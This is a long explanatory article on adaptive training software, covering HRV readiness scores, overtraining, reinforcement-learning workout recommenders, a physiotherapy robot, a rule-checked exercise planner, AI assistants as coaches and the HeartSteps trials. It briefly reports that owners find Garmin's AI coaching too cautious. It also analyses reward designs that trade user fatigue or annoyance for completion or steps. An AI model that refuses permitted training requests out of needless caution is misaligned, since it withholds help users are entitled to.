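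In the volume phase, an increase meant 5% more running and a cut meant 25% less. The adjusted group improved its 10 km time by 6.2%, compared with 2.9% for the group on the fixed plan. For a 50-minute runner, that is about three minutes compared with a minute and a half. The final analysis included 30 of the 40 runners, because seven dropped out and the researchers excluded three for missed training or long interruptions. Three of the dropouts had leg injuries, two on the fixed plan and one on the adjusted plan, which is too few to compare the plans' injury risk. The trial also can't show which of the three signals led to the greater improvement.

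Commercial scores are largely absent from this research. According to Schaffarczyk and Sperlich, most trials used apps and sensors only to collect HRV, and the researchers applied their own published rules. In *Impact of heart rate variability-based exercise prescription* (2025), however, an app prescribed training to sedentary adults, who improved about as much as those with a personal trainer. But the trainer also used HRV, so the trial compared the app with a human and did not test the HRV rule itself. WHOOP cites a 2020 study in which runners who followed its Recovery score had fewer injuries and made equal gains with less training, though its page gives no group sizes or injury counts.

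### What overtraining is, and why no device detects it

Google says that its coach prevents overtraining. In *Prevention, diagnosis and treatment of the overtraining syndrome*, the joint position of the European College of Sport Science and the American College of Sports Medicine, Meeusen, Duclos and colleagues (2013) use "overtraining" to mean the process of training harder and distinguish three possible outcomes.

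Functional overreaching is a short dip in performance. After rest, the athlete performs better than before. Athletes often seek it, for example at a training camp. In non-functional overreaching, performance stalls or drops and takes weeks or months to return, often with low energy and hormonal changes. Overtraining syndrome is a fall in performance, with disturbed mood, that persists despite weeks or months of recovery. Some athletes need years to get over it.

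These conditions differ mainly in how long recovery takes, so a doctor can often tell them apart only afterwards. An athlete in the second week of a slump could have any of them. No test confirms overtraining syndrome, so the doctor has to rule out other causes of the slump, including anaemia, thyroid disease, diabetes, glandular fever, inflammation of the heart muscle and eating disorders.

Overtraining also affects amateurs. Surveys of college swimmers and other endurance athletes found a rate of non-functional overreaching and overtraining syndrome of about 10% over a training cycle, and a third of non-elite adult runners reported at least one episode of the syndrome in their careers. These figures rely on people's memories and loose definitions.

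Meeusen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 13 competitive swimmers swam about nine kilometres a day for ten days at the same relative intensity. Seven completed it, three struggled, and three were so badly affected that they had to leave the study. The three who struggled had more disturbed moods and less muscle glycogen than those who coped. The same plan produced very different results, which is a strong argument for adapting training to the person. But a wristband doesn't measure mood or muscle glycogen, which set the struggling swimmers apart.

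Later work has not produced a test for overtraining syndrome. *Hormonal aspects of overtraining syndrome* (2017) concluded that nobody can draw precise boundaries between the three conditions. In *Diagnosis of Overtraining Syndrome* (2020), Cadegiani, da Silva and colleagues started with more than 45 possible markers and picked combinations that separated overtrained athletes from healthy ones without overlap. These combinations will probably work less well on new athletes, because the researchers chose them to fit this group. *The Impact of Inadequate Sleep on Overtraining Syndrome* (2024) reports that there is still no specific diagnostic tool. It also rules out creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from stressed muscle, because athletes have high levels anyway.

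A readiness score can't detect overtraining, and its inputs leave out the two things that define the syndrome, falling performance and disturbed mood. Nuuttila's rules came closer, since they included heart rate at a given speed and the runner's own account of fatigue. Treating every low score as a warning is also a problem, because an athlete who is deliberately overreaching should be tired. Software that cuts her training load at the first drop in her score may cancel training that was about to improve her performance.

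### Feelings and HRV out of step

An app's choice between HRV and self-reported wellbeing matters more if the two diverge. In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) compared them in 39 adults (21 men and 18 women) who wore a WHOOP band for three months. Every day the participants answered true or false to statements about how they felt and what they had drunk. The table gives average overnight HRV in milliseconds.

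| Statement | Days answered "true" | Days answered "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Felt stressed | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Felt nervous or anxious | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| Felt energized | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| Felt motivated | 63.1 | 65.3 |
| Felt recovered | 64.5 | 61.7 |
| Felt sick or ill | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| Drank any alcohol | 54.5 | 66.2 |

HRV showed no statistically significant difference with stress or nervousness. Contrary to expectation, it was higher on days when people felt less energetic or less motivated. But it was also higher when they felt recovered and lower when they were ill, so the "disconnection" in the paper's title is only partial. Alcohol made by far the biggest difference to HRV, about four times as large as the gap between feeling recovered and not.

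The study's evidence is weaker than its three months of data suggest. The analysis treated each day as a separate observation, although all the data came from the same 39 people. HRV differs a lot from person to person, so one participant with a naturally high HRV who seldom felt energetic could have produced much of the odd result. The study also compared feelings only with HRV, not with WHOOP's Recovery score. The researchers work for PepsiCo, which makes Gatorade and paid for the study.

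Hannon, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Daily Heart Rate Variability and Self-Reported Wellness*, got a different result from 424 daily observations over 14 days, with HRV measured by chest strap each morning under standard conditions. Higher HRV was associated with less fatigue, less stress and better sleep, but had no clear link with soreness. Together the two studies suggest that HRV and feelings overlap somewhat, more so when people measure carefully, and that HRV largely doesn't reflect muscle soreness.

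### The tired user with a high score, and the fit user with a low one

Suppose a runner wakes with heavy legs and a sore shin after three hard weeks, but she has slept well, her resting heart rate is normal, and her app shows a readiness score of 82. If the app then raises her training load, it is relying on measurements that don't cover the part that hurts. She could be injured, or fall into a slump that a few easy days would have prevented. Ungaro and colleagues quote an exerciser from an earlier interview study who had noticed their aches getting worse while the score stayed the same. The score also makes it harder for the runner to take her own complaint seriously, because a sore shin looks like an excuse next to something that looks like a measurement.

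Suppose a runner drinks three glasses of wine at a wedding and wakes feeling fine, with a readiness score of 28. The drop is real, but it is poor evidence that an easy run would hurt her. Missing one run matters very little. But if she has ten weeks to train for a marathon and keeps skipping runs for this reason, she may not be ready for the race, or she may learn to ignore the score even on a morning when she really is ill.

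Some false alarms come from chance variation alone. Several trials set the bottom of the normal range half a standard deviation below the average. If HRV varied randomly from night to night in a bell curve, about 31% of single nights would fall below that line, or two mornings a week. Using a seven-night average cuts this to about 9%, but the average responds slowly. If the runner catches flu and her HRV drops by a full standard deviation and stays there, the average takes four nights to cross the line. A designer can reduce false alarms by accepting slower detection, or the reverse, and the right balance depends on what the software does next. Many more false alarms are acceptable when a low score only prompts a question than when it rewrites the plan.

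### Which signal should win

Research tends to favor athletes' own reports over sensor data. *The Effect of Sleep Quality and Quantity on Athlete's Health* (2021) cites several studies in which self-reported mood and stress responded to training more consistently than objective measures did. *Integrative Proposals of Sports Monitoring* (2022) offers the explanation that a feeling combines information from the whole body and its surroundings, while a sensor isolates one quantity at a time. WHOOP argues, however, that a surprising score often reflects stress that soreness or mood alone would miss. This is plausible for ambitious people, who often don't notice that they are tired.

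The two kinds of disagreement probably need different rules. When the user feels bad and the score is high, the app should go by how she feels. The device doesn't know about her pain or exhaustion, resting by mistake means missing only one session, and she is entitled to refuse anyway. When she feels good and the score is low, the app has reason to ask her about illness, alcohol and pain, and to offer an easier session while keeping the planned one available. A single low morning score is weak evidence, but several in a row, with a higher heart rate at her usual pace, are much stronger. It would then be sensible for the app to make the easier session the default.

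In *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026) interviewed 17 regular exercisers who had used a WHOOP band or an Oura ring for at least three months. Many used the score to confirm what they already felt. One said that she knew when she needed a rest day but would feel lost without the number. Another, given a score of 80, asked herself whether she felt like 80 out of 100. Some used the score as a safeguard against their old habit of overdoing things, while one treated a green score as a game to see how much more he could do. The participants were mostly well-off, educated people who had kept wearing the device, so the interviews would have missed anyone who gave up on it because the scores upset them.

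One of the men, called Brian in the study, came close to that. He used to check his recovery score first thing in the morning, became "a little bit obsessed", and felt worse whenever it was low. Later he put off looking at it. His experience matters for any app that combines a score with the user's own rating, because a rating given after seeing the score partly reflects that score. Nuuttila and colleagues did not tell their runners the exact rules, so that nobody could influence the result. A consumer app should not hide its rules, but it can ask how the user feels before it shows the score.

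## Workout software that learns: limits as penalties or as fixed rules

In the trials of training guided by heart rate variability, researchers wrote the rules by hand. With reinforcement learning, software finds its own rules by trying actions, getting a numerical reward for them, and shifting toward whatever brings the highest total. Designers decide what the reward counts. If it counts finished workouts but not sore shoulders, the software will learn to avoid sore shoulders only when soreness keeps users from finishing workouts.

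### How a gym recommender builds a session

In *Personalized Recommender Systems for Gym Workouts*, Rosema, Torkamaan and Mansoury (2026) trained software to plan weight-training sessions for simulated users. The software picks each session's eight exercises one at a time.

At every step, the software works from its current information, called the state. The state includes the user's goal and experience, past sessions, the exercises already in today's plan, and an estimate of how much work the user can handle. The simulation also gives each user a true capacity, which the software has no access to.

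The software then chooses the next exercise and its dose. It can pick any of 217 exercises, two to six sets, two to 20 repetitions, and one of 21 weights, from 20% to 120% of the most the user can probably lift once. That makes 432,915 combinations per step, and some are absurd, such as six sets of 20 with a weight the user probably can't lift even once. Rosema and colleagues describe no rule that removes these combinations, so the software has to learn to avoid them from their low scores.

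The reward is zero until the session ends, when the software gets one score between −1 and 1. The researchers name seven components of the score. Three concern variety, and the others are fit with the user's routine, fatigue management, persistence, and the quality of the sets, repetitions and weights. Injury and pain are not among them. The score also covers only one workout, while overuse injuries can take weeks to develop.

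The software scores any component that falls below its minimum as −0.5 and adds it to the rest, so good scores elsewhere can make up for a failure. If all seven components counted equally, a session that failed on fatigue but scored 0.95 on the other six would get 0.74 overall. The software would choose that session, which wears the user out, over one that scored 0.70 on everything. The real weights differ, but any weighted sum allows such trades.

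### What the software can learn from a skipped exercise

In the most realistic version of the simulation, users can skip exercises, and skipping is the only feedback they give. The software multiplies the session's score by the share of exercises the user completed. A session that would score 0.90 drops to 0.675 if the user does only six of the eight exercises, which is less than the score for a plainer session that earns 0.70 and is finished. Rosema and colleagues acknowledge that favoring completion can compromise fatigue management or a sensible dose. The multiplication also raises negative scores when users skip exercises, so a session that scores −0.4 rises to −0.2 if the user skips half of it.

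After each skip, the software updates its estimates of how often the user skips in general, how much work they can handle, and which muscles they avoid. These guesses are reasonable in the simulation because the researchers built the simulated users to skip mainly when they have done a lot of work relative to their capacity. In a real gym, someone may skip squats because the rack is busy or their parking is about to expire. The researchers list equipment, pain, motivation, time pressure and social context as factors that only a study with real users would expose.

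Suppose a man skips the bench press because his shoulder hurts. The software might lower its estimate of his strength or infer that he avoids chest exercises. Either could help him by luck, but the software could also go on to prescribe an overhead press, which is at least as hard on a bad shoulder. If he finishes the bench press despite the pain, the software gives the session full credit and has no sign that anything went wrong.

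When a user skips an exercise, adapting the program is better than sending the same exercise again the next day, but it can also move the program away from the user's declared goal. A woman who wants stronger legs but hates squats may end up with a program full of exercises she doesn't mind doing. Asking "Why did you skip that?" would let the app distinguish her from someone who skipped an exercise because of a sore shoulder.

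In the simulation, the learning software did better than a set of handwritten rules on the more complicated task. When it had to choose both exercises and doses for users who could skip, it averaged a score of 0.82, against 0.48 for the rules. When it had to choose only exercises, the rules scored higher, 0.88 to 0.79. These scores measure a reward the researchers defined, so they don't show that anyone would get stronger or stay healthier. Personalization from skips also became less reliable when users' characteristics changed quickly and then reversed, as might happen when someone catches flu and recovers.

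### A price on risk or a ceiling on it

Suppose the designers add injury risk to the software's calculations. They could do this in two ways.

With a penalty, the software multiplies each session's risk by a weight that the designers choose, subtracts the result from the session's gain, and looks for the session with the highest score. With a constraint, it first discards every session whose risk is above a ceiling, then picks the one with the highest gain from the rest.

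A hard session might have a gain of 10 and an injury risk of 0.20, and an easy one a gain of 3 and a risk of 0.02.

| Session | Gain | Risk | Score with weight 30 | Score with weight 50 | Allowed under a ceiling of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 0.20 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 10 = 0 | No |
| Easy | 3 | 0.02 | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Yes |

The software picks the hard session at a penalty weight of 30 and the easy one at 50, switching at about 39. With the fixed ceiling, it picks the easy session at any weight.

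A weight of 30 means that the designers would accept one injury for 30 points of gain. Two sensible designers could choose different weights, and their software could then give the same user opposite workouts. Even a high weight can fail to rule out a hard session when the gain goes up. If the designers have made hard sessions worth twice as much when the race is near, the hard session scores 10 even with a weight of 50, and the software picks it again.

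A ceiling doesn't give way like this, but software that maximizes gain under a ceiling of 0.05 will tend to pick sessions with a risk just under 0.05, because risk below the ceiling isn't penalized. It will also reject a session with a risk of 0.051, however good. And a ceiling on each session does not limit the risk of the whole plan. Over 48 sessions, a risk of 0.05 each time gives a 91% chance of at least one injury, if the risks are independent. (Real risks per session are much lower, about one in 450 for a run in the Garmin study.) A designer could fix the tendency to pick sessions just under the ceiling by also penalizing risk below it. Limiting the risk of the whole plan requires a second ceiling, on the plan itself.

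Neither method works if the estimate of risk is wrong. If the software estimates the hard session's risk at 0.04, the session falls under the ceiling and is also chosen at a penalty weight of 50. Nobody can yet estimate one runner's injury risk with much accuracy, so a ceiling on risk is hard to enforce. Designers can more easily limit things the software can count, such as the length of the longest run, the number of sets, or the weight on the bar. Such a limit is only as good as the evidence linking the count to injury, but the software can check whether a session exceeds it.

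Stated limits and refusals work better as fixed rules than as penalties. If a runner says "three days a week" and the software treats her limit as a penalty, it will schedule a fourth day whenever the expected gain is large enough, though she never agreed to that trade. Bodily limits are less clear-cut, because all training carries some risk and a ceiling of zero would mean never training. Designers can set a fixed ceiling on risk and use a penalty to weigh risk against benefit below it. They can also use penalties for minor drawbacks, such as the annoyance of too many prompts.

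### A physiotherapy robot with a penalty for exertion

*Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty to limit how hard a robot pushes its patients. The humanoid robot leads people through shoulder exercises and sets the number of repetitions in each of 18 sets. Sensors on the arm count the repetitions. After every three sets, the robot asks how the exercise felt, and a language model turns the spoken answer into an exertion rating on a scale where 3 is moderate and 10 is maximal.

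The reward has two parts. The first, with a weight of 0.8, rises with the number of repetitions the patient completes as a share of the number they could manage that day. The second, with a weight of 0.2, is highest when the exertion rating is 3. The researchers say that without the second part the software would push patients at the risk of injury.

The weights favor asking for a little too much over asking for too little. If a patient could do ten repetitions and the robot asks for nine, the reward drops by about 0.15. If the patient rates the effort 4 instead of 3, it drops by only about 0.07. The rating has to reach about 4.5 before the extra effort lowers the reward as much as one missing repetition.

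An untested robot could hurt patients, so 33 clinicians and trainees, nearly all physiotherapists or occupational therapists, played the patients. The researchers sorted their behavior into three groups by how well they tolerated too much work. When the robot set too many repetitions, the high-tolerance group did 87% of them, the average group 53%, and the low-tolerance group 18%. The software then trained on simulated patients who behaved like these groups.

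The software learned to treat simulated patients with high and low tolerance differently. When patients improved during a session, it set targets about half a repetition per set above what the high-tolerance group could do, and almost no higher than what the low-tolerance group could do. On a bad day, it started as if the day were normal and reduced the repetitions from the third set on. The researchers report that it often overexerts patients who arrive tired, because it has no information about their condition before the session. They suggest an assessment at the start.

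Another gap in the design is that the trained software doesn't use the exertion rating when it chooses the next target. The rating affected the reward during training, but the choice depends only on the set number, the patient's tolerance group, and the repetitions completed in the last two sets. One example answer in the paper, "Still painful and I could do with a drink", scores 7 for exertion. A patient who gave that answer and kept completing the repetitions would get the same next instruction as one who felt fine. A fixed rule that stops the exercise whenever a patient mentions pain would be easy to add and would not depend on any weight.

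Sorting people into three groups is also rather coarse. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees*, had 15 stroke survivors reach for a button that a robot arm held in 100 different places. Some had more trouble reaching high and others reaching far. The researchers compared each person's times with those of ten people who had not had a stroke, and built a separate map of difficulty for each patient. These maps accounted for about 83% of the variation in how much slower the patients were. An adaptive system that only moves the button farther away would make the exercise much harder for one patient and hardly any harder for another.

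### FITTER: a language model with a fixed safety check

A language model can write a whole exercise plan without learning from trial sessions, and a separate program can check the plan against fixed rules. In *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this design with a system called FITTER, using the health records and Fitbit data of 300 people who had had cancer and 100 who had had a stroke. The records did not include exercise goals or access to equipment, so the researchers made those up.

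FITTER first draws up a list of limits for each patient. Some come from fixed rules about conditions and symptoms, and others from a database of drug side effects. A language model then checks the patient's profile for dangers that the rules missed. It can add limits but cannot remove any. For example, a patient who should avoid vigorous exercise gets an effort ceiling of 6 out of 10, and a patient at risk of falling gets no activities with a high fall risk.

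Next, the language model writes the plan in five steps: the type of exercise, how often, how hard and how long, the weekly total, and how to progress over 12 weeks. At each step it gets relevant passages from four medical guidance documents. Finally, ordinary code compares the plan with the list of limits and corrects whatever breaks them. If it shortens a session, it also recalculates the weekly minutes, then checks everything again.

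Li and colleagues compared FITTER with five other ways of prompting the same language model, including a single plain request and a request to criticize and revise its own draft. A separate language model judged the plans and found no violations in 98.5% of FITTER's, compared with 75.8% to 85.8% for the other methods.

This gap probably overstates the difference in safety. The judge saw only the plan and the list of limits, not the patient's records, and FITTER had already used the same list to correct its plans. The other methods got the patient's profile but, as the researchers describe them, not the list. The researchers therefore interpret 98.5% as a measure of how well the plans followed the list, not of clinical safety.

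Clinicians were less impressed than the model judge. Four clinicians reviewed 80 of FITTER's plans, with one reviewer per plan. They found 51 plans free of safety concerns, had partial concerns about 27, and considered two unsafe. They would have used 37 as written and 35 with changes, and rejected eight. One reviewer worried that a patient taking fentanyl might fall if the dose came close to exercise time. Others thought some plans started too gently for people who were already fairly active. No clinician reviewed the other methods' plans, so only the model judge compared them with FITTER's.

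The best evidence about fixed rules comes from the ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of FITTER at a time. On the 300 cancer patients, the full system produced violation-free plans 99.0% of the time. This fell to 82.0% without the guideline passages, 76.3% without the language model's safety review, and 62.0% without the fixed check at the end. Without that check, FITTER did worse than the single plain request, which must have produced violation-free plans for at least 67% of the cancer patients even if all its plans for stroke patients were violation-free. One possible reason is that FITTER's plans give more exact doses, and an exact dose can break a limit that a vague one doesn't.

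The language model's input included the limits, but the model still broke them in more than a third of the plans. The researchers chose a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, because it could run inside the secure system that holds the patient data. The assistants people now use as coaches are far more capable and would probably break fewer limits. Code that enforces an effort ceiling works equally well with a weak or strong model, but it can't prevent a danger that nobody listed, such as the timing of the fentanyl.

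### General assistants as coaches

Some athletes now get training advice from general-purpose AI assistants. road.cc's *Can an AI chatbot coach you through a 250-mile epic?* (2026) is about a cyclist who asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to coach him for a ride to Cardiff. Since June 2026, Strava has let subscribers connect Claude to their accounts and ask about their training history, readiness and goals. Gadget's *Strava gets an AI running coach* (2026) lists some of Strava's suggested questions, such as "Are my easy days easy enough?"

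Claude can read the data but can't change anything in Strava. The company warns that Claude's answers may differ from the user's Runna plan. A runner's plan could therefore call for intervals while Claude recommends rest, leaving her to choose. Unlike a watch, though, Claude can ask about her shin.

According to the5krunner's *QUICK READ* (2026), owners have also complained that the AI coaching in Garmin's paid Connect+ service is too cautious, but Garmin will keep it that way.

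Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document about how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and also to give weight to their long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic". Their example of respecting this right is a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the user's way.

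Suppose a runner tells Claude that her shin aches and asks for a harder week. Following the bug example, Claude would warn her that the ache could be a bone injury and then write the harder week. But a stress fracture is harder to undo than a bad bug fix. The constitution's weight on wellbeing could justify offering her an easier week instead, or asking her to see a doctor first. The constitution leaves this balance to Claude's judgment, which works much like a penalty with unwritten weights.

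It also tells Claude to be more careful with requests that unlock behavior it would normally avoid than with requests to be more cautious. A training app that followed this rule would accept "go easier on me" at once but scrutinize "ignore the pain and push me". Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in the user's interest, though they accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. The gym recommender has a different aim, since its reward for any session with a positive score grows with the share of the session that the user finishes.

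OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said one section balanced the user's autonomy with precautions against harm, a balance Anthropic also wants. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes matter to a coach, because a runner who says that her shin pain is just a tight calf may be wrong, and an assistant that has only her pace and heart rate can't tell.

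Both documents set out aims that the models don't always meet. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs may not match its ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

The constitution generally prefers judgment to firm rules, but it favors rules when mistakes would be very serious, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The first two conditions could well apply to a runner with bone pain. A company that builds a coaching app on Claude can add its own rule, such as forbidding any increase in load after a user reports bone pain, because the constitution allows businesses to restrict what Claude does in their products. A runner who talks to Claude directly can ask it in January never to plan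 more than three runs a week. But if she asks for a fourth run in March, Claude has to judge whether she has changed her mind for good reasons or is acting on the kind of impulse she set the limit to prevent.

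## Activity prompts in the HeartSteps trials

HeartSteps, a phone app that university researchers in the United States have worked on for about a decade, suggests short walks to inactive adults. Because a short walk takes little effort, sending too many suggestions is unlikely to injure anyone, but it may irritate people until they ignore or delete the app. The researchers measured how quickly the prompts lose their effect, and they built later versions to send fewer when that happens.

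HeartSteps is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a program that offers support when it is likely to help. At several decision points each day, a rule uses data about the user to choose between sending a particular message and sending nothing. Seewald, Smith and colleagues (2018) explain in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* that the app fitted its suggestions to the user's location, the weather, the time and the day of the week, since a message about bad weather can be jarring on a sunny day.

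### Randomizing every prompt

To find a good rule for prompting, the researchers first ran a micro-randomized trial. Everyone in this kind of trial has the app, whereas an ordinary trial would give it to half the participants and compare the two halves. Each time the app could send a prompt, the software randomly decides whether to send one. The researchers can then compare what the same person did after a prompt and after no prompt, hundreds of times.

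The trial lasted 42 days, and 37 sedentary adults completed it. Each had five decision points a day, from the morning commute to after dinner, or 210 per person and 7,770 in all. According to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024), at each point the software sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.30, a suggestion to get up and move for a minute or two with probability 0.30, and nothing with probability 0.40. That comes to about three prompts a day. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) reports that the researchers started with two a day in pilot testing and then raised the number.

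Participants chose the five times themselves, could rate a suggestion with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and could turn the suggestions off for up to 12 hours at a time. To go a week without suggestions, they would have had to turn them off 14 times.

The researchers counted steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a prompt to walk now, but only a proxy for being more active. If a prompt moves someone's walk from five o'clock to four, the step count after the prompt rises but the day's total stays the same.

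### How the effect faded

Without a prompt, participants took an average of 253 steps in those 30 minutes. A prompt of either kind added 35 steps, or 14%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions added 59 steps, while suggestions to get up and move had no detectable effect. Even three prompts a day, at 35 extra steps each, would add only about 105 steps, or roughly a minute of walking.

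At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the usual count. By day 29, according to Seewald and colleagues, the effect was no longer detectable. If the effect fell in a straight line from 271 steps and averaged 59 over the six weeks, it would have reached zero around day 27, and the prompts would then have reduced people's steps. The decline may not have been a straight line, though, and with 37 people a small remaining benefit would have been hard to detect.

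People may respond less to prompts because of habituation, meaning they stop noticing a repeated message, or because of burden, the effort and irritation each interruption causes. A habituated user may not mind the prompts, and more varied messages might regain their attention, whereas a burdened user needs fewer messages. Step counts look the same in both cases, so the trial could not show which was responsible.

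### An algorithm that counts later losses

The second version of HeartSteps replaced the fixed probabilities with reinforcement learning. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm, designed for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm sets the probability of sending a walking suggestion.

The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. With a logarithm, going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a few very long walks don't dominate what the software learns.

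Software that maximized only this reward would prompt too often, because a prompt's benefits tend to come before its harms. The algorithm therefore keeps a running total of recent prompts, called the dosage. At each decision point it multiplies the old total by 0.95, then adds 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the last decision point. Each prompt's contribution halves in a little under three days. Someone prompted at every opportunity would approach a dosage of 20. In the first trial, people with a higher recent dosage responded less to the next prompt and tended to take fewer steps later.

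From the dosage, the algorithm estimates the delayed effect of one more prompt, meaning how much reward it would cost at later decision points. It then compares this cost with the prompt's immediate benefit, which it knows only roughly. If 70% of the plausible values for the benefit are higher than the cost, it sends the prompt with a probability of 70%. (This method of choosing is called Thompson sampling.)

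A prompt that gains steps now can lose them overall. In an invented example, a lunchtime prompt adds 40 steps but makes the user a little more tired of prompts, so each of the next ten brings 5 fewer steps than it would have. Whether the software should send the lunchtime prompt depends on how it counts those later losses. The last row of the table reduces the losses by 10% for every decision point that passes.

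| How the software counts (invented numbers) | Gain now | Later loss | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 30 minutes only | 40 | 0 | 40 | Send |
| All later losses in full | 40 | 50 | −10 | Hold back |
| Later losses, discounted | 40 | 29 | 11 | Send |

After a week of heavy prompting, another prompt might reduce the user's step count by 8 each time instead of 5. The discounted loss would then be 47 steps, which would be another reason for the software not to send the prompt.

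Liao and colleagues chose the discount rate by running the algorithm on simulated users built from the first trial's data, and all three tuning runs led to the 10% rate in the table. At that rate, a step lost two days later counts for about a third as much as a step lost now, and a step lost a week later counts for about a fortieth as much. The algorithm therefore protects a user's response to prompts over the next few days but gives almost no weight to a user slowly tiring of the app over several months.

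In the simulations, 29 of the 37 users got a higher total reward than with a simpler algorithm based only on the next 30 minutes. The two algorithms also modelled users' ordinary activity differently, so the gain isn't all due to accounting for later losses. The simulated users also tired of prompts in the way the researchers' own model assumed.

### Two people in the pilot

Liao and colleagues also reported on the first eight people to use the algorithm. Seven of them took more steps after their decision points than they had in an initial week without prompts, and the average gain for all eight was 125 steps per half hour. This is weak evidence because the pilot had no comparison group. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with Fitbit users, in which people who received no study prompts still gained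 about 390 steps a day in the first month.

Two of the eight participants are more informative than the average. Participant 4 took 38 fewer steps per half hour once the prompts began. The algorithm estimated that the benefit to this person had fallen below zero, but it kept sending prompts with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, or one or two a day, which the researchers thought was probably too many.

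Prompts continued partly because an estimated effect below zero still left some chance that they helped. The design also keeps the probability of a prompt between 0.1 and 0.8, so that the algorithm keeps learning and the researchers have data to analyse afterwards. A user who doesn't benefit from the prompts will still receive about 45 of them over 90 days if always available, though those prompts may help later users.

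Participant 7 responded strongly, taking 231 extra steps per half hour, and the algorithm kept prompting because the prompts worked. Around 10 July the response began to weaken, which did not surprise the researchers, given how many suggestions the participant was receiving. The algorithm had a suitable way of cutting back, but the probability of a prompt did not really start to fall until 16 July. Liao and colleagues said they were revising the algorithm in response to both cases.

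### What later versions changed

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces how HeartSteps changed over its four deployments up to January 2026. The first trial was in the Midwest, the second and third were with people with raised blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth was with people with obesity in the Southwest. Over these trials, the team dropped options that didn't work, added sensors and changed what the reward measures.

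Their survey also describes a compromise in the second and third deployments. Ideally, the software would learn from each user how much a prompt now reduces their later activity, but one person's step counts are too few and too noisy. The deployed software instead used an estimate from everyone in the first trial. In this respect, it would have treated a man in Seattle who tired of prompts unusually fast like an average volunteer from Michigan.

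The later trials also ran longer. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the second lasted 90 days and the third 270. It also describes a fixed rule that the software may not send a message to interrupt a long period of sitting within an hour of any other notification. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* is the protocol for a HeartSteps trial in which the software randomizes both kinds of suggestion for each participant throughout 12 months.

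In the next version, the team plans to optimize how users feel about physical activity instead of their steps, and to pair walking suggestions with something pleasant. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people's feelings about exercise are a better predictor of whether they keep it up than short bursts of activity are.

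A watch can count steps, but the app has to ask users about their feelings, which interrupts them again. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes this burden in its model of HeartSteps. In this model, too many prompts or surveys lower a user's engagement with the app, which makes later prompts less effective. Each day the algorithm decides whether to ask about the user's commitment to being active, and then whether to send a walking suggestion.

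In a test on 42 simulated users, each based on a real participant, asking every day worked best when surveys did no harm. Never asking was better when surveys did some harm and the user's commitment made little difference to whether a prompt would help. The selective algorithm had a clear advantage when surveys did a little harm but the answer could change the decision to send a prompt. Nobody has yet tried the algorithm on real users. Still, the results complicate the advice that a training app should ask why someone skipped the bench press. The question is worth the interruption when the answer would change the next session, but otherwise asking it every day uses up the user's goodwill.

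### Comfort or responsiveness

Users are interrupted less when HeartSteps withholds prompts, but the second version does this to keep them responsive to later ones. Its reward counts only steps, and it penalizes a prompt only for reducing future steps. A user's annoyance therefore matters only if it makes that person walk less.

The algorithm adjusts how often it prompts users by whether they walk, without measuring how they feel about the prompts. Most of the time this probably makes little difference, because people who are fed up with prompts tend to stop acting on them, but some keep walking anyway. Suppose a woman's father died of a heart attack, and every prompt makes her feel guilty, but she walks each time. Because her response never weakens, the algorithm doesn't cut back and may send her four prompts a day. A man who finds the prompts cheerful but never walks will get fewer and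 fewer.

Software that maximized total steps over exactly 90 days would have no reason to hold back on the last day, when there are no later prompts to make less effective, even though a tired user would find the prompt just as annoying as the day before. The HeartSteps algorithm avoids this problem because it doesn't count down to an end date. A company could run into it if its software predicted that a subscriber was about to leave.

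The trial by Lee and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, shows that users' complaints can matter little when an algorithm is rewarded only for steps. They enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users for 60 days and analysed 7,711. Everyone outside the control group received one prompt a day. For one group, a learning algorithm chose among six themes and two delivery times, but it could not choose to send nothing. Users could rate each prompt, and the algorithm used the ratings to help predict steps. A thumbs-down therefore mattered only if it improved the prediction, and ratings were not among the most important inputs.

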